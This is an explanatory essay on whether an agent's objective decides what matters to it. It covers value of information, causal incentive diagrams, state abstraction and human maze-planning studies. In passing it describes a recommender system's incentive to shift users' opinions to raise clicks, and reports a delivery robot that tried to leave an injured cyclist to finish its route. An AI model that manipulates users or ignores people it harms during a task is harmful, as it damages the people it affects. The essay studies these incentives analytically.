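# Whether an agent's objective determines what counts as meaningful in its environment

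## What does it mean for an objective to decide what is meaningful?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. Its objective is whatever scores those choices, whether written as a utility function, a reward or a goal. The agent has reason to attend to things that affect the score. Some writers go further and hold that the objective determines what everything in the world means to the agent. Their best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent whose only objective is to maximize the number of paperclips. In their view, people are just material or obstacles to such an agent.

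A delivery machine carries a box of medicine down a narrow hospital corridor as a nurse walks towards it. To the machine, she could be an obstacle to steer round, a likely delay, the only person nearby who can open the ward door, or someone who might get hurt. If its sensors miss her, she has no meaning for it.

In a study by Senft, Satake and Kanda (2020), *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?*, a robot played a clerk in a mock shop with aisles 95 cm wide, and 23 participants walked past it while shopping. The software took laser scans of the room, removed everything already on its stored map, grouped the remaining points, and tracked clusters of human size up to 20 metres away, updating ten times a second. When a cluster lay between the robot and its goal, the robot left its straight path and moved towards the wall once the person was less than four metres away. It turned its body by 60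 degrees when the distance between them divided by their relative speed fell below 1.8 seconds. The software therefore represented a person as a cluster of points with a position and a speed, although the designers had more than that in mind and write that "people are not dynamic obstacles".

### Agents, environments and scores

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, set out the standard picture. The agent sends actions to its environment, and the environment sends back perceptions. Each perception has two parts, an observation and a number called the reward, which indicates how good the agent's current situation is. One of their toy examples pairs "cold" with 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0. The word is the observation and the number is the reward. The agent does well to the extent that it makes this quantity large:

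V = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ is the reward after the second, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The claim that every goal fits this form is known as the reward hypothesis, and whether it is true is an open question. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) assumes it for his purposes but asks for a fuller philosophical treatment.

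To apply the formula to the corridor, suppose the machine earns 100 points for delivering the box and loses one point per second. When the corridor is empty, driving straight takes 20 seconds and scores 80, while hugging the wall takes 24 seconds and scores 76, so driving straight is better. Now suppose the nurse is in the way. If the machine drives straight, it is equally likely that she steps aside (80 points) or that they block each other and the trip takes 40 seconds (60 points), so the expected score is 70. Hugging the wall still scores 76, so that is now better.

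The nurse lowers the machine's best achievable score from 80 to 76, so she is an obstacle. Suppose instead that the ward door is locked, she can open it, and the route around it takes 60 seconds. The machine can then reach only 40 points without her but 76 with her, so she is a resource. Her role changed because the door was locked, although the objective stayed the same.

Legg and Hutter write that, strictly speaking, reward is "an interpretation of the state of the environment", and that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. They think the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and assigns rewards, and they include it in the environment only for convenience. The need for this interpretation is a large part of why it is tempting to say that objectives decide what is meaningful. Neither the nurse nor the box comes with a reward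 value, and until something supplies one, no outcome in the corridor is better than any other for the machine.

### Valued for its own sake, or for the sake of something else

The machine stays close to the wall because keeping its distance would take longer, and time matters because each second lowers the score. The explanation ends there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the same structure with helping people in need. Helping is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs may be good because it pleases them, but the chain eventually has to reach something whose goodness does not derive from anything further. Whatever is at the end of the chain has final value, and the links that lead to it have instrumental value.

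The encyclopedia entry uses the traditional word "intrinsic" for the end of the chain. Korsgaard (2012) argues in *Two distinctions in goodness* that philosophers often conflate two contrasts. In the passage Langton (2007) quotes, one contrast is between things people value for their own sakes and things they value for the sake of something else. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that derive it from another source. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) likewise distinguish final value from intrinsic value, which depends on a thing's internal properties.

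An engineer can make a nurse's comfort an end for a delivery robot by adding a line to its objective, and can delete that line the next day. Presumably, neither edit changes whether her comfort is good in itself. Here, "valued for its own sake" means only that the objective scores a feature apart from its effects on anything else.

Final and instrumental value can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a second machine earns the same points for delivery but loses 10 if it frightens someone. In the encounter above, both machines hug the wall. To tell them apart, an onlooker would have to see a situation where frightening the nurse causes no delay, such as one where she reliably flattens herself against the wall when something comes at her. The first machine then drives straight, because that scores 80 and giving way scores 76. The second machine would score only 70 for driving straight, so it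 gives way.

Robotics papers use similar vocabulary but differ on whether other people's interests are part of the robot's goal or only a means to it. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) describes a robot that should "repeatedly overcome human movers in a rapid and reliable fashion". Giving the human more space makes a successful pass more reliable, while giving less makes it faster, so the paper treats space for the human as a means to getting past. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while enabling other agents to reach theirs, and lists comfort among eight principles for judging such robots. If designers wrote that definition into the score the robot is built to maximize, other people's success would count directly in its objective, but using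 a principle only to evaluate the robot from outside does not have that effect.

### Four claims inside one word

Someone who calls the nurse "meaningful" to the machine could be making any of four claims, and there can be cases in the corridor where only one of them is true.

The machine may have *registered* her, meaning that she left a trace in its internal state. Her footsteps shake the floor, which slightly changes the readings in the wheel motors' log. None of the machine's choices depend on that change, and no term in its score refers to it. Nothing in the machine uses the change to represent a person either, so the machine can't be wrong about her.

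A feature can also be *decision-relevant*, which means that its value can change which action is best under the objective. For example, a porter is about to step out of a side door, on the side the machine is about to take. The best path depends on whether he steps out, but he is behind the door and no sensor has picked up any trace of him. Decision theorists would say that information about him has value, meaning that the machine could expect a better score if it saw him before choosing.

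Something can also be meaningful in the sense of being *valued for its own sake*. Suppose the designers deduct points for every minute that the nurse is in pain, and she has a sore knee. The machine can't detect the problem with her knee or do anything to help it. Her pain still lowers the score, but it doesn't affect what the machine should do.

Last comes *content*, what a signal or internal state is about and so what it can be right or wrong about. A tall laundry trolley stands in a side bay that the machine will never enter. A tracker like the one in the mock shop, which looks for unmapped clusters of human size, could well report a person there. The report is about a person, and it is false. There was no person to register, nothing on the route depends on the report, and the score ignores it. (One could object that the state is only about human-size things, in which case it was right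 about the trolley. Settling that requires a theory of what gives a state its content.)

An agent can track a person closely without caring how that person fares. People confuse attention with concern mostly because the two tend to occur together in ordinary life. But a pickpocket also studies where a tourist is looking, and a machine can model a person in detail while giving that person's welfare no weight. In *SHINE (2024)*, a pedestrian walking head-on towards a robot first moves to pass on one side and then changes to the other. The robot's software detects the change of intention and switches its own path to match. Either a planner that scores comfort or one that scores only travel time could use that prediction, so its quality is no evidence of which kind of planner is using it.

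Measured courtesy is not much better as evidence. *Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025) mentions metrics such as the time a robot spends in someone's personal space, which researchers often define as a radius around the body. An objective built on that metric scores distance, which is different from comfort, as the mock shop experiment showed. Participants rated the robot warmer and more likeable when it turned its body as they passed. The robot is nearly round, so turning freed almost no room and would barely change a score based on clearance alone. Participants called the turning robot "caring", though some felt watched, and one description of the robot that slid past without turning was that it had no interest in humans. But the planner produced the turn from the 1.8-second rule, so the care, if it was care, came from the people who chose that rule.

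Workers who share a floor with robots seem to want more than one of these things. In *But Where Are You Going?*, Fraune and Knepper combined five studies at a large warehouse and found that workers wanted robots to indicate when they had sensed people and also to prioritise people. The first wish is about whether the robot registers people, and the second is about what it does afterwards. A robot could prioritise people for the sake of throughput.

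An agent's behaviour does not always show whether its objective determined what it treated as meaningful. In October 2025 a cyclist in Jersey City, New Jersey, collided with a delivery robot and, by his own account, suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. *배달 로봇 때문에 뇌진탕·골절* (이, 2026), a Korean newspaper report that draws on NBC, reports that the robot then tried to leave to complete its delivery and that bystanders blocked it with their legs. The manufacturer said that its vehicles strictly follow traffic and safety rules, and declined to give details while legal proceedings continued. Several faults could explain the robot's behaviour. Its sensors may never have registered the man on the ground. They may have registered an object that the software classed as something other than an injured person. The software may have classed him correctly but had no action available except to carry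 on. Or the score may have given his injury no weight. Each fault would need a different repair, and only the last is a fault in the objective.

### The strong thesis and its weaker relatives

The strong thesis holds that an agent's objective determines what the agent registers, what is relevant to its decisions, what it values for its own sake, and what its internal states are about. Abel's example of a hiker shows why this is appealing. For a hiker returning to camp by way of a bridge, being west or east of the bridge matters, while drifting clouds and a passing bird are probably irrelevant. If the hiker had a different aim, the clouds might matter a great deal.

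The thesis already faces a problem if it means that the objective alone decides what is meaningful, because the locked door turned the nurse from an obstacle into a resource without changing the objective. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a more careful example, in which a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades, and the model receives each applicant's gender and high school. In the imagined cohort, race influences which school a student attended and the school influences the grade, while gender has no influence. The best predictor therefore ignores gender, even though gender is one of its inputs. Its predictions can vary with race, which it never receives, because the school carries that information. If the school is removed from the inputs, the predictions can no longer respond to race, even though the objective is still accurate prediction.

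A defender of the strong thesis could instead claim that the objective determines what is meaningful *together with* the agent's sensors, available actions and beliefs, and the structure of its surroundings. That is more plausible, but with enough additions it is no longer a claim about objectives. A more useful test is to vary only the objective, keep the other factors fixed and see what changes. The result differs for each sense of "meaningful", so it makes sense to split the strong thesis into four weaker ones.

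**The relevance thesis** is the safest. "Best action" means best under some objective, so once the agent's beliefs and options are fixed, the objective determines which features can change the best action. No experiment could refute this. Experiments can only show whether a real system's choices respond to the features that should affect them.

**The registration thesis** is empirical. The robot in the mock shop is a small counterexample, since it tracked people up to 20 metres away whether or not they stood between it and its goal. A defender may point out that engineers built the tracker for the sake of passing people, but then the engineers' objective explains the tracking and the robot's own does not. Systems that learn their internal states make a fairer test. One could train two in the same corridor with the same sensors, one to deliver boxes and one to sort staff by uniform, and check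 whether an outsider can recover the colour of a nurse's uniform from each system's internal states. The thesis gains support if the colour can be recovered only from the sorter, and loses some if it can also be recovered from the delivery robot.

**The value thesis** looks true by definition, since "valued for its own sake" means that the objective scores the thing. But the objective that designers wrote down may not be the one that governs the machine's choices. Suppose a trained machine slows down for the nurse even though slowing loses it points and its written objective includes nothing about her. That counts against the claim that the written objective captures what the machine values. A defender can always reply that the machine's real objective must be a different one. Unless we can identify the real objective without inferring it from the behaviour, that reply makes the thesis impossible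 to refute.

**The content thesis** is the hardest to test, and much of the evidence consists of arguments. If new software makes the machine in the corridor wash floors but leaves its tracker unchanged, the tracker still reports a person three metres ahead. The report still seems to be about a person, and still seems false when the object is a trolley. If that is right, the content survived a complete change of objective. A defender's best reply is that the tracker's reports were about people only because somebody wanted a machine that could find people, so their content did depend on a goal, though never the machine's own.

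## How does an objective sort observations into those that matter and those that do not?

Decision theory can put a price on each feature that might change an agent's best action. Everitt and colleagues trace the definition to Howard's work of 1966. It compares the best score the agent can expect if it sees the feature before choosing with the best score it can expect if it chooses without looking. The difference is the value of information:

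VoI(X) = E[ maxₐ E(score | a, x) ] − maxₐ E(score | a)

Here X is the feature, x is the value it takes, and a is an action. In the first term the agent picks the best action separately for each x, and the outer E averages over the possible values of x. In the second term the agent has to pick a single action for all values of x.

Suppose the delivery machine can take either of two routes. It earns 10 points for taking route A if that route is empty, and 6 points for taking route B in any case. The probability that a person is standing in route A is 0.2. Whether the machine benefits from checking route A first depends on what happens when it meets someone there.

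### The price of seeing a person

If the machine can push past a person and still earn 9, then A has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8 for a machine that hasn't looked. A machine that looks and sees a person still does better in A, earning 9 rather than 6. Looking has no value here because it never changes the machine's choice.

If the person blocks the way, A is worth only 2 when someone is there. A machine that doesn't look should still take A, which is worth 8.4 on average. A machine that looks can switch to B whenever it sees someone and averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, so looking adds 0.8 to the average.

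Now suppose the machine can push past again, but the designers deduct 100 points whenever it does. Meeting someone in A scores −91, so choosing A without looking has an expected score of −10.2, and the machine should take B, which always scores 6. If it looks first, its expected score is again 9.2, so seeing whether someone is in A adds 3.2 points.

| If a person is in A | Score of A with a person | Best expected score without looking | Best expected score with looking | Value of seeing the person |
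|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine pushes past | 9 | 9.8 (takes A) | 9.8 | 0 |
| The person blocks the way | 2 | 8.4 (takes A) | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Pushing past costs 100 | −91 | 6 (takes B) | 9.2 | 3.2 |

Whether an observation matters depends on both the objective and the physics of the environment. When the machine can push past the person and the objective includes no penalty, the value of seeing the person is 0. If the person blocks the machine's way instead, the value rises to 0.8 under the same objective. If the machine can still push past but the penalty is added to its objective, the value rises from 0 to 3.2.

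The value of looking also depends on the machine's beliefs. Let p be the probability it assigns to someone being there. In the case where the person blocks the way, looking is worth 4p points if p is at most one half and 4(1 − p) points if p is higher. The value peaks at 2 points when p is one half and is zero when the machine is certain either way. A machine that is wrongly certain that nobody uses the corridor would calculate that looking is worthless, even with the 100-point penalty.

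The 3.2 comes from the 80% of trips when A is empty, on which a machine that looks can take A and score 4 points more than it would by taking B. Varying the penalty shows that the 3.2 doesn't measure how much the objective counts the person. A penalty of 2 points makes shoving people bad, but looking is still worth nothing, because A with a person in it scores 7 and B scores 6. The value of looking starts to rise when the penalty passes 3, reaches 3.2 when the penalty is 19, and stays there even for a penalty of a million. With penalties above 19, the machine would avoid the person even without looking, by always taking B.

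The colour of the walls has no value in any of these cases, as long as it carries no information about who is in the corridor. If the hospital had lights that turned the walls of A red whenever someone walked in, seeing the colour would be worth exactly as much as seeing the person.

### Useful, but not worth watching

Suppose the person who may be in A is a porter who helps with the box, so that A pays 14 when he is there and 10 when he isn't. A beats B either way, so seeing the porter is worth nothing. But the machine expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 14 = 10.8 if it leaves his presence to chance and 14 if someone guarantees it. It would be worth paying up to 3.2 points to make sure that he is there. (That this equals the earlier 3.2 is a coincidence.)

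Everitt and colleagues use the established term "value of control" for this second quantity, the rise in the best expected score if the agent could decide how a feature is set. Obstacles can have a value of control too. A guarantee that nobody is in A would raise the machine's best expected score by 0.2 points if it can push past people, 1.6 if people block the way, and 4 if pushing past carries a 100-point penalty. The designers added this penalty to protect people, but it also means the machine would gain 4 points instead of 0.2 by keeping them out of the corridor. That gain falls to 0.8 if the machine can look without losing points before it chooses, because it can then take B when someone is in A.

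The machine may still do nothing about the porter, because it may have no way to call him. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), an agent can value control over a variable that it cannot influence, but it has an incentive to control the variable only if its actions can affect it. A button that summons the porter for 2 points would create that incentive, since 14 − 2 is more than 10.8. The nurse's sore knee had value of control, but no button affected it.

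Controlling a variable can also help the machine by giving it information. Suppose a lamp over route A flickers at random. Wiring the lamp to light up when someone is in A gains 0.8 points if people block the way, because the machine can then choose its route by the lamp, while fixing it permanently on or off gains nothing. *Understanding Agent Incentives* notes this difference between holding a variable at one value and choosing the rule by which it varies.

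### What a causal diagram can rule out

People often know what affects what without knowing the exact payoffs. Everitt and colleagues use only this causal knowledge. They draw a node for each feature, one for the agent's decision and one or more for its score, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into the decision marks something the agent sees before it chooses.

To test whether seeing a feature could help the agent, one adds an arrow from the feature to the decision and checks whether the feature carries any information about the part of the score that the decision affects, beyond what the agent's other observations and its own choice provide. If it carries none, seeing it cannot improve the score, whatever the payoffs are. Setting the feature's value can help only if a chain of arrows runs from the feature to the score after one deletes the arrows from observations that the agent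 could ignore without lowering its score. The agent has a reason to influence the feature through its own decision only if a chain runs from the decision, through the feature, to the score. The paper calls this reason an instrumental control incentive.

Everitt and colleagues proved that these tests find everything the arrows alone can reveal, since wherever a diagram fails to rule out a positive value, some set of payoffs produces one. But the tests don't measure how much an observation is worth. In the corridor, wall colour has no arrow leading to the score, so the diagram rules out any value in seeing it. The person has such an arrow, and the diagram is the same for all three rows of the table above, although seeing the person is worth 0, 0.8 and 3.2. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives, and that it requires someone to know the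 causal structure beforehand.

The diagrams also distinguish the variables an agent would benefit from observing from those its choices already respond to. In the grade-prediction example, when the model receives the applicant's school, adding race as an input would not improve its predictions, although they already vary with race. Once the university withholds the school, adding race would improve the predictions, although they no longer vary with it. Anyone who judged whether the model treats applicants differently by race only by whether adding race would help it would therefore be wrong in both cases.

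Another of their examples is a system that picks posts for a user and scores points for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the system can have an incentive to change those opinions. A more emotional user's clicks might, for instance, be easier to predict. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the system cannot change them, so they have value of control but no control incentive.

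Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the system by the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. Posts would still influence opinions, but changed opinions would no longer affect the score, so the system would gain nothing by changing them. It would still have a reason to offer posts that the user wants to read. This works only if the prediction model does not reflect the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

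### Why an agent would ignore free information

Value of information is never negative for an ideal agent. The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967. An agent that has seen x can always do what it would have done without looking. Choosing the best action for each x therefore does at least as well, on average, as choosing one action for all of them:

E[ maxₐ E(score | a, x) ] ≥ maxₐ E(score | a)

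The two sides are equal when a single action is best whatever x is, which is why seeing the porter is worth nothing.

The theorem is about expected scores, so a particular look can still turn out badly. A shadow in A might make the machine take B when the corridor was empty. The proof also assumes that the agent revises its probabilities correctly, and that looking carries no penalty and has no effect except to inform the agent. Any of these assumptions can fail in a hospital. If the machine loses a point for each second and needs one second to look into A, looking loses more than the 0.8 it gains when people block the way. The best policy is then not to look, even though the person's presence is decision-relevant.

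Information can slow learning even when it takes no effort to obtain. Suppose the machine has to learn the payoffs by trying the routes, and the walls can be any of eight colours. If it keeps a separate record for each combination of colour and person, it has 16 situations to learn about instead of two. If all colours are equally common, each record gets an eighth of the experience it would get if the machine ignored colour. An ideal agent would work out that colour makes no difference and pool the records, but a limited one may do better if it never records the colour.

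*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives general bounds on this trade-off. It measures regret, the total score an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. For one standard learning algorithm, the main term of the guaranteed limit on regret grows with the square root of the number of situations the agent tells apart. Reducing a million situations to a hundred would shrink that term by a factor of 100. But if the agent lumps together situations that differ in their rewards or in what they lead to, it can keep losing points in every episode, however long it learns.

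### Which situations count as the same

A state abstraction is a rule for grouping situations together. Abel gives the example of an agent trying to reach the exit at the far end of a wide, empty hallway. The agent's position across the hallway doesn't affect how it should move, so it only needs to track how far along it is. If the hallway is a grid N positions wide and M positions long, this reduces the N × M positions to M.

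Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), whose scheme Abel sets out, ordered five definitions of when a difference between situations doesn't matter. Under the strictest, bisimulation, two situations are equivalent if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of situations that the agent treats as one. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that washes dishes. Where the dishes are and how dirty they are matters to the task, but new wallpaper in the kitchen does not.

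The table applies the five rules to the corridor where the machine can push past a person. An action's value here means the total score the agent can expect after taking it.

| Two situations count as the same if they have… | Merges wall colours? | Merges "person" with "empty"? |
|---|---|---|
| equal rewards and equal chances of what comes next (bisimulation) | yes | no |
| equal action values, however the agent behaves afterwards | yes | no |
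| equal action values, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards | yes | no |
| the same best action, with the same value | yes | no |
| the same best action | yes | yes |

Route A is worth 9 with a person in it and 10 when empty, so any rule that compares values separates "person" from "empty". Only the last rule merges them, because the machine should take A in both cases. If the person blocks the route, the best actions differ, and none of the rules merges them.

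The last rule seems to follow most directly from the idea that only decisions matter, and it can lead a planner to a worse choice. For example, suppose the machine starts at a junction. It can drive to a near entrance, where a person always stands and the rest of the trip earns 9 points, or to a far entrance, which is always clear and where the rest of the trip earns 10. Reaching the far entrance loses half a point more. The rule merges the two entrances because the best action at both is to drive straight on. The far entrance is better, by 9.5 to 9, but a machine that plans with the merged description treats both choices as leading to the same place and picks the near one, because reaching it loses fewer points. The rule has discarded a difference that doesn't affect what to do at the entrances but does affect which one to drive to. Abel reports that the first four rules preserve optimal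 behaviour, while the last does not always do so.

Exact sameness is rare outside examples, so practical versions of these rules allow a tolerance. If action values may differ by up to 1 point, "person" and "empty" merge in the corridor where the machine can push past. Abel gives a limit on what an agent can lose this way:

loss ≤ 2εR / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the tolerance, R is the largest reward in a single step, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The guarantee is loose, since with γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 permits a loss of up to 2 points out of a possible 10.

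With a tolerance, the objective also no longer fully determines how the agent groups situations. If the tolerance is one point, the agent can group a situation worth 9 with one worth 10 or one worth 8, but it can't group all three because 10 and 8 are too far apart. The objective doesn't determine which pair to choose. Even when a best grouping exists, the agent may not be able to find it. Abel cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compact abstraction is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

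Grouping situations alone can also miss similarities that involve actions. A person on the left of the corridor and a person on the right present the same problem in mirror image, but none of the five rules merges them because the machine should steer right for one and left for the other. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted and the left leg when the right is planted. His method groups situation-action pairs, so it can treat the two steps as the same.

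Rosas also proposes a rule for how fine the grouping should be. He proves that the error in an agent's estimate of the best achievable score is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two errors. The first is how far the agent still is from solving the simplified problem, and the second is how much the simplification distorts the real one. Under this rule, the agent starts with a coarse grouping and refines it once the first error has fallen to about the size of the second, because further practice on the simplified problem then gains little. In tests on small standard problems, agents came close to the best possible score while discarding much of the information about situations and actions. On this account, what an agent distinguishes depends partly on how much it has learned, even if its objective never changes.

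### Models with the people left out

An agent can also drop detail by using a world model that is wrong about the world and right about the score. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues introduced the principle of value equivalence for such models in 2020. To apply it, take a set of ways of behaving and a set of functions v that assign a value to each situation. For every combination, calculate

expected reward now + γ × E[ v(next situation) ]

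A model is value equivalent to the real environment, relative to those sets, if it always gives the same result as the environment. It doesn't have to predict the next situation correctly.

If the machine that can push past people has no sensor for looking into A, it could use a model in which the hospital contains no people and route A always scores 9.8. Each real trip through A scores either 10 or 9, but the model's expected score is exactly right, and so is every route the machine chooses with it. This is probably the clearest case for the strong thesis, since the objective and the machine's limited options have together removed people from its model.

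Adding the penalty of 100 lowers the true expected score of A to −10.2, but the old model still gives 9.8 because it contains no person to whom the penalty could apply. The machine can't correct the model by reading its new objective alone. It needs fresh experience, or old records that it had no reason to keep. A richer model that represented people would have been harder to learn and would not have raised the score under the old objective, but it could have carried over to the new one. A separate set of theorems covers how much an agent with many goals must learn about its surroundings.

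### Curiosity and prediction

Designers often train agents to gather information or predict what comes next, in the hope that useful distinctions will emerge. Neither target is the same as value. If the walls can be any of eight equally likely colours, learning the colour yields 3 bits. Learning whether someone is in A yields 0.72 bits, because the answer is usually no. An agent that ranked observations by information would look at the walls first, even though the colour is worth 0 points and seeing the person is worth 0.8 if people block the way.

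Kandemir and Çelikok study this problem in active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions for their expected reward and for the information they should yield. In one case they construct, the agent already groups its observations correctly and knows the rewards and how each group leads to the next. But it still seeks information about which particular observations each group produces. It therefore chooses the action that earns less reward of the two available, because that action leads to many distinct observations. It keeps losing reward as long as there are enough new observations to see.

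An obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own next internal label, such as "in a corridor", instead of raw observations, as some recent AI architectures do. Kandemir and Çelikok show that this can fail in a different way. Their example is like two rooms, each with two buttons. Only the left button in one room and the right button in the other have a small chance of opening the way to a reward. Any press that doesn't succeed sends the agent to one of the two rooms at random.

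The accurate description distinguishes the two rooms, since their best actions differ. But the agent then has to predict which room comes next, and both are equally likely. If it labels both rooms "in a room", its next label is almost always the same, and so is easy to predict. An agent that chooses its description by how well it predicts its own labels will therefore merge the rooms. Each press then has half the chance of success it would have if the agent knew which room it was in. Further experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the agent's actions can't depend on a distinction it no longer makes, and the labels it collects fit the merged description perfectly. Requiring the agent to predict its rewards as well doesn't help.

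Selecting the description by value helps because all the candidates then have to account for the same thing, the score the agent can achieve. In the same example, an algorithm that selects this way has far smaller losses.

The result applies only to agents that predict labels they made themselves. Raw observations would show that there are two rooms, so an agent that scores its descriptions by how well they predict those observations avoids this failure. The example was constructed to produce the failure, so it shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. The paper is a preprint from October 2026. Its authors disclose that AI systems found the counterexamples behind its lower bounds, but say they checked the work repeatedly.

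Kandemir and Çelikok also compare information and value as guides to exploration. An agent should keep trying an option as long as it might be underestimating its value. After n tries, the likely size of that underestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while the information from one more try shrinks in proportion to 1/n. After 100 tries, the first has fallen to a tenth and the second to a hundredth. An agent that relies on curiosity therefore stops exploring too early and can give up on the best action for good. Taking the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled, fixes this. If the objective is fixed, though, the corrected agent still has a weaker guarantee than a comparable agent that explores by value.

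The ranking reverses when the objective can change. In another construction, an adversary watches what the agent has learned and then chooses the next goal to exploit the gaps. An agent that tracks only the uncertainty relevant to a given goal can stop choosing the right action and lose points at an almost constant rate. The repaired information-seeking agent does much better because its estimate of what it doesn't know isn't specific to one goal.

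## Do people and machines take in only what their goals require?

In the corridor, the machine paid for looking, if it paid for anything. People often pay afterwards. Someone with a street map on the table can see every road without effort, but keeping them all in mind while planning a route is hard, and most of them make no difference to it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a simplified version of the problem. They keep a detail only if it improves the plan by more than it costs to hold:

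value of a representation = score of the plan it leads to − number of details in it

The score here measures how well the plan works in the real problem, because a plan can look excellent when it leaves something out. In one example, a person pictures pulling a coffee table across the living room but leaves out the couch. They imagine the move going smoothly, then stumble over the couch when they try it.

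To test the idea, Ho and colleagues had people steer a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the middle and seven blue blocks, which the paper calls obstacles, although many of them are not in the way. In the model, the planner loses one point for each move and one for each block it keeps in mind.

Suppose a block closes the left-hand route, which would otherwise take 12 moves, while the right-hand route takes 15. A planner who leaves out that block moves the dot left and keeps pushing against the block, losing a point each time. A planner who keeps it in mind loses only one point and sends the dot right, so the block is worth including even though the dot never goes near it. Another block stands next to the right-hand path, but the dot would take the same path without it, so keeping that block in mind would lose a point for no benefit.

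### What people remembered of the mazes

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw a picture of it with one block highlighted and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of that block they had been at any point. They earned ten cents for reaching the goal in time and nothing extra for their ratings. When a block's predicted chance of being worth keeping was one standard deviation higher, awareness ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, were 0.133 higher, or nearly one step on the original scale. The effect was about as large when the blocks vanished before anyone could move, so that people had to plan the whole route first (0.115), and when people gave their ratings after planning but before moving (0.106).

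People can misjudge what they attended to, so Ho and colleagues also tested memory. After each maze, they showed 78 people two blocks and asked which one had been in it. The new mazes included blocks that were far from the best path but essential to choosing it, like the one on the left-hand route above. The model predicted both how often people were right (a coefficient of 0.65) and how confident they were (0.10). On the usual reading of such a regression, the first coefficient means that the odds of a right answer nearly double with each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction.

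The researchers used two more groups to test whether planning was responsible. One group looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task. The other collected "breadcrumbs" along paths that earlier participants had taken, and so made the same moves without having to plan them. Once the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered, the coefficient for accuracy fell only slightly, to 0.58. For awareness ratings it was 0.054, about half the smallest of the earlier figures. Much of the effect found in the ratings therefore also appears in people who only looked at the maze or moved through it, so the memory test is better evidence that planning was responsible.

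In the final version of the experiment, the blocks were hidden until people moved the mouse over them. People were more likely to uncover the blocks that the model selected, and they looked at them for longer. The researchers also compared their model with ten other predictors, such as a block's distance from the goal or from the path taken. On each of the nine measures, removing their model worsened the fit the most or second most of any predictor.

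This is good evidence that planning shapes what people hold in mind. It is weaker evidence for the registration thesis, which says that the objective determines what leaves any trace at all. The maze changed from trial to trial, but everyone who planned had the same objective, to reach the goal. The group with the unrelated task comes closest to showing what happens when the objective changes and everything else stays fixed. Also, someone can register a block but still give it a low rating or forget it a minute later.

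The experiments can't show anything about what people value, because the participants had no stake in the blocks themselves. They remembered some blocks well because those blocks were in the way.

### The blocks next door

The software that produced the predictions doesn't show how people know which blocks to ignore. It planned with every possible set of the seven blocks, 128 sets in all, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say that they don't mean this procedure as a description of how people think. Presumably a person has to look at a block, however briefly, to find out that it doesn't matter.

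In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Castanheira and colleagues suspect that spatial attention makes a rough first selection. They reanalysed two of the earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which 35 people studied each maze for six seconds while keeping their gaze on its centre, then solved it from memory. In the first experiment, people who were more aware of a block were also more aware of the two blocks nearest to it (coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and less aware of the two furthest away (−0.13 for each). This held after the researchers controlled for the planning model's predictions. People can therefore notice a block that is irrelevant to the plan because it is next to a relevant one.

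People's reports matched the planning model slightly better when the relevant blocks were mostly on the left or mostly on the right. Some people also favoured one side whatever the maze required. The strength of this habit was stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between mazes that had the relevant blocks mostly on one side and mazes that did not.

Castanheira and colleagues therefore changed the model to average each block's predicted relevance with that of any neighbours within three squares, as if attention were a spotlight too wide to pick out a single block. The revised model predicted people's reports better in all three datasets, although in the new experiment the improvement came only from mazes with relevant blocks on both sides.

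One reviewer questioned whether ratings of awareness are a fair measure of attention, but they at least agree with the other measures. Across blocks, the ratings correlate at 0.86 with accuracy in the memory test and at 0.76 with how often people uncovered a block with the mouse.

Surprisingly, people solved mazes faster on trials where their reports were further from the planning model's ideal. Nearly everyone did well, solving 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds, so performance varied little. The researchers think layout affects speed in ways the model leaves out. Still, if holding exactly the right blocks in mind makes people efficient, they should have been faster when their reports were closer to the ideal.

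Attention that spills over onto neighbouring obstacles may be useful. Castanheira and colleagues suggest that people learned or evolved it because obstacles in real scenes often come in groups. If so, people notice the extra block because such attention helps them on other occasions, rather than because their objective in this maze requires it.

### Seeing what pays

Natural selection could have built such habits, and some researchers think it has shaped perception far more thoroughly. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon helps the user move a file, although the file itself isn't blue. In his view, perception likewise shows creatures what helps them survive and reproduce, and hides what is really there.

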